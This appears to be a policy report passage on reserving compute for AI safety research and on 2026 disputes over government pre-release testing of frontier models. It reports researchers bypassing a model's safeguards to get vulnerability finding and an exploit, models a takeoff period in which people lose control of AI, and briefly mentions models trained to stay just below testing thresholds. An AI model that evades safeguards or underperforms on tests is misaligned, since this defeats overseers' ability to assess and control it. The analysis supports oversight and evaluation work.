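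Even a small share for outsiders would be large by academic standards. One percent of OpenAI's 2025 fleet would be about 17,400 chips, more than three times as many as Isambard-AI has. A rule that reserved 20% of a company's computing power for safety, but none of that for outsiders, could help independent research less than a rule that gave outsiders 1%.

### Who gives up the computing power

Any chip reserved for safety research has to come from some other use. Gan, an economist, built a mathematical model to work out which use should give it up. In the model, a single AI company divides its computing power among three uses:

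*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

Here *x* is the share for capability research (which makes models more powerful), *s* is the share for safety research, and *i* is the share for serving customers. If safety gets ten percentage points more, the other two together must get ten fewer.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. At any moment, the risk is

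risk per month = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>

The term *h* is the risk of having a model that capable for another month, *k* is the risk from each further step in capability, and *S* is the safety knowledge gained so far. Each rise of about 0.69 in *S* halves all later risk, so safety knowledge does more good the earlier it is gained.

The regulator's choice is then:

choose *x*, *s* and *i* over time to minimise *H*, subject to *C* ≤ *B* and *D* ≤ *L*

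*H* is the total of all the monthly risks, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. *C* is the value of the services that customers lose, and *B* is the most the regulator will let them lose. *D* is the longest delay to any level of capability, and *L* is the longest delay allowed. Delay is limited because a rival could otherwise overtake the company. The company must also eventually reach the end of the takeoff period.

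#### The baseline numbers

Gan takes the main risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The company's computing power doubles every six months. Customers may lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

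The value of service rises with the square root of the computing power behind it. Cutting the customers' share of computing power from 45% to 35.2% frees 9.8 percentage points for safety and reduces the value of their service by 1 − √(0.352 ÷ 0.45), or about 11.5%.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
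| Constant shares, paid for by customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Same cost to customers, but most safety work comes early | 50% | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |
| Constant shares, paid for mostly by capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

The last row applies only if customers could never use more than 45% of the computing power. Whether customers or capability research should give up computing power depends on whether customers can use the research chips as soon as the takeoff ends. If they can, slowing research does much more harm, because it delays a big improvement in service. In the baseline, capability research should give up some of the computing power when customers could use less than 63.5% of the total after the takeoff.

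The answer also depends on how much of its computing power a company already uses for research. Gan finds that if the share is above 64%, capability research should give up some of its computing power, whatever happens to the chips later. He thinks Anthropic is above this threshold, because at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers.

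But that 73% includes free users and internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. If about 6% of that was safety work, roughly 62% of the total would remain, including some ordinary internal use. The 66% is a minimum, so Gan may still be right, but the published accounts aren't enough to tell.

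#### When safety research also advances capability

Some safety research, such as work on getting models to follow instructions, also makes models more powerful. In Gan's model, this spillover speeds up progress, so a given safety share causes less delay and customers lose less. A regulator who knew about the spillover could justify requiring more safety research.

Gan tested fixed rules against 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten without spillover, where safety work does not advance capability, choosing a rule in advance raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the best rule of the same kind for that case. With spillover, the gap grew to as much as 5.9 points at the baseline budget, even if customers could use all the freed chips. Knowing whether spillover was present would have closed this gap. Finding out how much safety work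 advances capability may therefore be more useful than getting the percentage exactly right.

The probabilities deserve little confidence because they follow from assumed risks, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not as estimates. The model also assumes that a regulator can see how a company uses its chips and enforce rules on that use, and it doesn't distinguish between a company's own safety researchers and outsiders. Its most useful result for a drafter is probably that safety research should get the most computing power, relative to customers, early in the takeoff.

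### Three ways to compel a share

A law could require cloud owners to sell computing capacity to researchers, tax AI companies and use the money to buy capacity, or require developers to reserve part of their own capacity for researchers.

| Design | Who pays | How to verify it | How to comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to sell | Researchers or their funders; the cloud owner too, if the law caps the price | Invoices, usage logs and researchers' complaints | Offer old chips, scattered chips or time that the owner can interrupt |
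| Levy | AI companies, and partly their customers through higher prices | Audited accounts, then the public buyer's own records | Move spending into a category or country that the levy misses |
| Fixed reserve | The developer, through lost sales or slower research | Auditors with access to records of what each chip ran | Relabel ordinary work as safety research |

#### A duty to sell

A duty on cloud owners would cover many more chips than a duty on developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The duty would need its own statute, because the essential facilities test is hard to meet when several companies have chips to sell.

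Cost is the main weakness of a right to buy computing power at the market price. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, a modest evaluation project of 100,000 GPU-hours would cost $300,000. Most of the academics surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues had no cloud budget, so such a right would help them very little. It would be more useful to well-funded evaluators who can't find enough chips at short notice.

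Cloud owners may also have sold their capacity years in advance. Tom's Hardware puts the total value of Anthropic's named deals for computing power at about $800 billion. Some of these deals run until 2036, and Anthropic can't easily leave most of them. Forcing an owner to take back chips it has already promised would lead to lawsuits. The duty should therefore apply to new data centres, before the owner signs contracts for their full capacity. It should also state how many chips must work together in one cluster, since 1,000 chips spread over 50 sites are no use for a large experiment.

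#### A levy

According to Gan, the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. A levy on spending would be easier to check than a reserve, because officials would need to know only how much a company spent, not what its chips were doing.

Anthropic spent about $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. If spending continued at that rate, a 1% levy on it would raise about $179 million a year from Anthropic alone, nearly 18 times CAISI's budget. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would buy about 60 million GPU-hours, more than Isambard-AI can provide in a year. A public body could then allocate this time as it would time on a public supercomputer.

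A levy on spending would need to cover equipment leases, because a levy on purchases alone would miss them and encourage companies to lease more. Anthropic's reported minimum purchase commitments leave out leases, and its lease deal with Broadcom alone is worth about $161 billion. The public buyer would also need long contracts, because computing power bought at short notice usually costs more, according to Anthropic.

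Like public computing time, a levy would suit research on open-weight models best, though it could also pay for API use of closed ones.

#### A fixed reserve

The most detailed proposal for a reserve is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026. It would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, such as 25%, for safety research whose code and results they publish, or to donate that computing power to outside safety non-profits. At least another 70% would go to outside customers, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The proposal's main aim is to slow down frontier AI, but a government could adopt the safety reserve without the minimum for customers.

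The option to donate is important for outsiders, but companies could still keep all the work in-house or donate to a non-profit friendly to them. To guarantee independent research, the law would have to set a separate minimum for outsiders and let a public body choose them.

The AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5% and raising the minimum once the rules work. This cautious approach conflicts with Gan's result if the takeoff has already begun, because safety would then get its largest share late. Governments can avoid the conflict by running the pilot before the takeoff, and the AI Futures Project recommends a pilot of 5% to 20% now.

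IFP, an American think tank, proposes that governments set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Companies would give up nothing until the danger appeared. But outside researchers need time to hire people and develop methods, so they would find it hard to make good use of resources that arrived suddenly.

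### Telling safety work from capability work

A reserve for the company's own staff would be the hardest of these designs to police. Cloud providers can often tell whether chips are training a model or answering queries, but the same training run can serve either safety or capability research. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), lists what officials would have to verify under different rules. Even its simplest safety minimum, which takes computing power from customers and not from capability research, depends on how the company classifies its work.

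Companies don't yet keep the records needed to verify a reserve of computing power. Anthropic runs its computing power as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". It relied on best-effort labels to estimate that 6% of research computing went to safety. To check a 25% reserve, an auditor would first need the company to label every large job when it started, and would then have to compare a sample of the labels with the code and the results.

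The AI Futures Project proposes checking whether a company publishes its results instead of checking the purpose of its work. A company that used its reserve to make models more powerful would bear the whole cost and have to share the results with its rivals, so it would have much less reason to cheat. Auditors would mainly need to confirm that it had published everything.

This solution is clever but has limits. A company might keep its best models and code out of the safety experiments to prevent leaks, which would make the research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions for secrets, with auditors deciding disputed cases. A company could also meet the requirement by publishing a large amount of uninformative work. And if a published method was designed for the company's own models, the company may benefit from it more than its rivals do.

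Reserving computing time for outsiders avoids part of the problem. A university can't secretly put its results into the company's next product, and the company gains nothing by mislabelling research it doesn't control. Reviewers would still have to watch for applicants who relabel their work, but they can check a few hundred applications more easily than auditors can check every computing job inside a frontier developer.

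The share could be very small if it came with access to the company's models. One-thousandth of OpenAI's 2025 fleet would be about 1,740 chips, or 15 million GPU-hours a year. A tester who needed 3,000 two-hour runs on 16 chips each to look for a rare behaviour would use 96,000 GPU-hours, so this share could support more than 150 such tests a year. The law should count the GPU-hours that outsiders actually use on the agreed models, and carry over any hours they lose because the company set up their access late.

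## Settling disputes over priority and delay

Even when a law gives several outside parties the right to test a model before release, they may still argue over who goes first and how long customers must wait. The US government took part in three such disputes in 2026. In each, officials delayed something without announcing an end date, and the parties settled by bargaining.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

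On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June to cut off every foreign national.

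Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

Accounts of what followed differ on how long the suspension lasted. Fortune (2026) gives two weeks, Spencer Fane gives 18 days, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* gives roughly three weeks. The dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explain most of the difference:

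- On 12 June the order took effect, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.
- On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide.

The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and customers lost access to Fable 5 for about 19 days. Only the American organisations that got Mythos 5 back early were without it for two weeks. Many of Anthropic's other Mythos partners waited longer, because the company was still negotiating their access on 30 June.

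The outage also affected more people than the order covered. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own staff, but not to American citizens. Americans lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but Anthropic is the public's only source for this.

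Anthropic settled the dispute by training a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with the testers, and computing power for testing. The order itself gave testers no access, but it put the government in a strong position to ask for more.

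#### A doubtful legal basis

The Commerce Department relied on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology, and on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order applied to foreigners from every country, not just those named in the regulation. It also doubts that letting someone query a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the weights or source code.

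The department's best reply is that a foreign company could collect enough of a model's answers to train an imitation. But the department's rules on sharing software with foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one. Mayer Brown adds that three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The order therefore seems to have had a weak legal basis, at least for customers who only used the models over the internet.

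Nobody got a quick ruling on this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and its case was still pending when the controls ended a week later. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require a formal review.

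MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* notes that Anthropic was already suing the government over what it called illegal retaliation, after a dispute about military uses of its models. The lawsuit does not show that the June order was also retaliation, but that suspicion was hard to dispel because the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

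On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It had planned a wider launch, but the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners and that the government approved each one. OpenAI put this more mildly, writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

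The stronger version is probably right. TechSpot relays a report that Sam Altman told his staff the administration would approve customers case by case, and that the request followed concerns in two White House offices. One of them, the Office of the National Cyber Director, was also behind the later dispute over British testing.

After briefing officials for a month, OpenAI expected some kind of staggered release, but not a limit of about 20 partners, according to Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here*. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the administration agreed to a public launch on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

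No law required OpenAI to wait. Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and its framework was still unfinished. But after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

If officials were mainly worried about Sol, the delay was also broader than it needed to be. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, yet Terra and Luna were delayed too. A rule based on measured hacking ability might have allowed both to be released on 26 June.

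### Britain's place in the queue

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). UK AISI had not tested it, which ITPro describes as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release the same week.

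On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The official reason, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. An unnamed official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that claim only if US agencies had finished testing the model first.

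LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls the measure a ban and says it caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Most other reports describe a request, which is more accurate because nobody has published an order. The request probably does explain why Anthropic withheld the model, but its date is not public. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, says Anthropic gave UK AISI no reason. A letter from the institute, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, says only that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

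The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited several weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland. The Indian Express notes that he did not list every model.

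Since then, UK AISI has tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so it has regained early access to OpenAI's models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI plans to run the same test on other companies' models. It's unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked if the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

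| Dispute | Basis for the demand | Length | Rule on order or timing | Deadline for officials | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control letter | 18 days | None published | None announced | A lawsuit, too slow to matter |
| GPT-5.6 | Request, linked to a voluntary executive order | 13 days from preview to public release | Framework unfinished | None announced | None, though OpenAI could legally refuse |
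| UK AISI's access | Request, citing an unpublished policy | About six weeks from the release of Mythos 5.1 to the announced reversal | None published | None announced | None; Britain lobbied |

Both companies accepted that the government should have some say over releases. Anthropic wanted a law letting officials block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process, and OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" for later models. Developers naturally prefer rules that limit officials' discretion. But Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that supports AI regulation, also called for a clear process that treats every company alike.

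### The cost of waiting in line

Suppose that American, British and European testers each want 20 business days with a new model. If they take turns, they need 60 business days, or 12 weeks. If they all start on Monday 4 January 2027, they finish on Friday 29 January, but if they go one after another, the last finishes on 26 March. (These dates ignore public holidays.)

Epoch AI found that the median lead in model capability lasted about seven weeks. The table compares that lead with four ways of arranging the tests.

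| Arrangement | Total time | Compared with a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 12 weeks | 171% |
| US agencies first, then the other two together | 8 weeks | 114% |
| US agencies start one week before the others | 5 weeks | 71% |
| All together | 4 weeks | 57% |

A developer that waited for all three bodies in turn would therefore usually lose its lead before it could sell the model. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 exactly 12 weeks after Fable 5, so if Fable 5 had entered such a queue on its release date, it would have come out on the same day as the model that made it outdated.

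These percentages are the worst case, because testing can overlap with the developer's own final checks. But the overlap doesn't make a 12-week queue acceptable, since few developers have a nearly finished model three months before launch.

Parallel testing saves time only if the developer provides enough computing power. Over 20 business days, a tester that can make ten two-hour runs at once has a 94% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. If three testers share that capacity equally, each completes about 920 runs and has only a 60% chance. Pooling their results would restore the 94% chance, but together they would have completed no more runs than one tester could have alone.

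#### Lost revenue and extra detection

The cost of a delay depends mostly on how much more the developer would earn with the new model. Suppose a company has revenue of $52 billion a year, or $1 billion a week, and the new model would increase it by 10%. Each week of delay then costs $100 million in sales, so a four-week delay costs $400 million and a 12-week delay costs $1.2 billion. The 12-week delay would cost $240 million if the increase were 2% and $3 billion if it were 25%.

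These are sales, not profits, and some customers would buy later, though those who leave for a rival may not come back. Delay also hurts customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price 20% below Fable 5.1's, so a delay would have kept some of them paying more for an older model. During the June suspension, security specialists argued that losing access put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

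The next table shows what testers could detect with each extra week, using the same two-hour runs, ten at a time, with three days set aside for setup and analysis. The last column shows how much harm the rare behaviour would have to cause for the extra week to be worth $100 million. It assumes that there is a one in ten chance the model has the behaviour, and that finding it would prevent all of that harm.

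| Weeks of testing | Chance of seeing the behaviour | Gain from the last week | Harm that would justify the last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | | |
| 2 | 73% | 35 points | $2.8 billion |
| 3 | 88% | 15 points | $6.6 billion |
| 4 | 95% | 7 points | $15 billion |
| 5 | 98% | 3 points | $35 billion |

For the second week, the calculation is $100 million ÷ (0.35 × 0.1), or about $2.9 billion. A serious attack on a bank or a power grid could plausibly cost that much, so the second week looks worthwhile for a model that might help with one. The fifth week is hard to justify unless testers have found something suspicious or the possible harm is catastrophic. A developer that chose the length of testing itself would tend to stop too early, because it loses the sales while other people would suffer most of the harm.

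However, extra computing power costs far less than extra time. The second week adds 840 runs. If each run uses 16 chips for two hours, at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, they cost about $81,000 in total. A developer that allowed 28 runs at once instead of ten could fit them all into the first week and avoid a $100 million delay. A regulator should therefore ask for a higher rate limit before asking for more time.

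More computing power can reveal greater abilities as well as rarer behaviour. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes UK AISI tests that limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, although the institute has used up to 100 million in other experiments and expects larger budgets to improve performance. But computing power can't replace the time people need to design a new test, which Apollo Research lacked with Claude Opus 4.6. Extra weeks are most valuable when testers see something they can't explain with their existing tests.

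### Rules that could settle a dispute

Each of the rules below would have helped in at least one of the 2026 disputes, but all of them can be abused.

| Rule | Whom it favours | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel testing | Developers, and testers who would otherwise come last | The developer splits one small allowance of computing power among all the testers |
| Mutual recognition of results | Developers and countries with few testers | The developer takes its model to the most lenient body |
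| A fixed clock | Developers, who can plan a launch | The developer answers questions slowly until time runs out |
| Release by default | Developers | The developer hands over a poor version and waits |
| Hold by default | Regulators | Officials do nothing, then demand favours for a decision |
| Extension only on a stated finding | Developers, and testers with good evidence | Testers exaggerate a minor flaw to gain time |
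| An independent referee | Whoever has less bargaining power | One side appoints a friendly referee or floods a fair one with complaints |
| A fast appeal | Companies with good lawyers | A developer sues over every hold to discourage the next one |

Parallel testing would have removed most of the conflict over British access. The White House had a reasonable concern, since an American agency may want to fix its own systems before a powerful hacking model spreads, but a one-week head start would partly address it. If UK AISI had to wait for a complete American review with no deadline, it could have no time to test the model before release.

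Mutual recognition would save more work, because one country's test would count in the others, but it would also remove the safeguard of repeated testing. If three testers each have a 30% chance of missing a danger, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. If two of them accept the third's result instead of running their own tests, the chance rises to 30%. Real testers use similar methods and tend to miss the same things, so the actual loss of protection would be smaller.

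Countries could sensibly recognise each other's routine tests and divide up the harder ones. The agreement reported in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* is a modest step in this direction. Britain and Canada will work on compatible security standards and explore coordinated evaluations, but they have not promised to accept each other's results. Full recognition would be harder with the United States, because outsiders can't check a result from a classified benchmark.

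#### What happens when the clock runs out

The most important choice is whether models are released or held by default. Holding them lets an understaffed agency keep a harmless model off the market without ever explaining why, while releasing them means an overworked agency may let a dangerous one through. Release by default seems better for now, because testers' methods are too immature to justify an indefinite veto, but only if the agency can extend the test when it finds something specific.

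A stated finding should identify the model version tested, what it did, how often, and what more time would settle. It should also explain what the model adds to existing tools. Requiring this explanation would have exposed the central disagreement over Fable 5 on the first day, when Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that could help settle such disputes. It rates a way around a model's safeguards by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easily someone could use it and find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low for added ability. But it would probably score high for ease of use, because it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Regulators should therefore decide in advance how much weight each rating gets, and should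 not leave the scale to developers, who would benefit from low scores.

A referee, perhaps a judge with technical advisers and a security clearance, could settle arguments about whether a finding is strong enough. The referee would need to decide within days. Courts should be able to hear an appeal afterwards, but the Legion case shows that an appeal alone is not enough, because officials can win by delaying if a hold continues until a court rules.

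Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could also prevent disputes by publishing a control that shows which technical thresholds concern the government. Companies could then see roughly where they stood before launch. Testers would still need some secret tests to catch models trained to stay just below those thresholds.

#### A workable timetable

A combined rule for a model that its developer wants to release in early March 2027 could work as follows (again ignoring public holidays):

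1. On Monday 25 January, the developer gives the model to its home government.
2. On Monday 1 February, it gives the other approved testers the same version, with a guaranteed number of runs for each.
3. Testing ends on Friday 26 February, and the developer may release the model the next day unless a tester has filed a written finding.
4. If a tester files a finding on Thursday 25 February, the release waits while a referee considers it. The referee decides by Tuesday 2 March.
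5. If the referee agrees, testing continues until Friday 12 March. A further extension needs new evidence.

The longest ordinary delay under this timetable is seven weeks from the first handover, about the same as the median lead. Without a finding, it's five weeks. Any hold beyond 12 March would need a separate power to block dangerous models, with its own standard of proof.

Dangers that emerge after release need a faster procedure. Officials could, for example, order a suspension of up to three days and then have to persuade the referee to extend it. They should give the developer their evidence with the order. Under this rule, Commerce could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to defend the order by 15 June.

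This timetable would have given OpenAI a date for GPT-5.6, but a national law could not have settled the British dispute. If Britain had barred companies from releasing a model there until UK AISI had tested it, Anthropic could have complied without handing over Mythos 5.1, because it wasn't offering the model to anyone in Britain. A guaranteed place for foreign testers therefore requires an agreement with the United States, preferably one that sets the length of any American head start.
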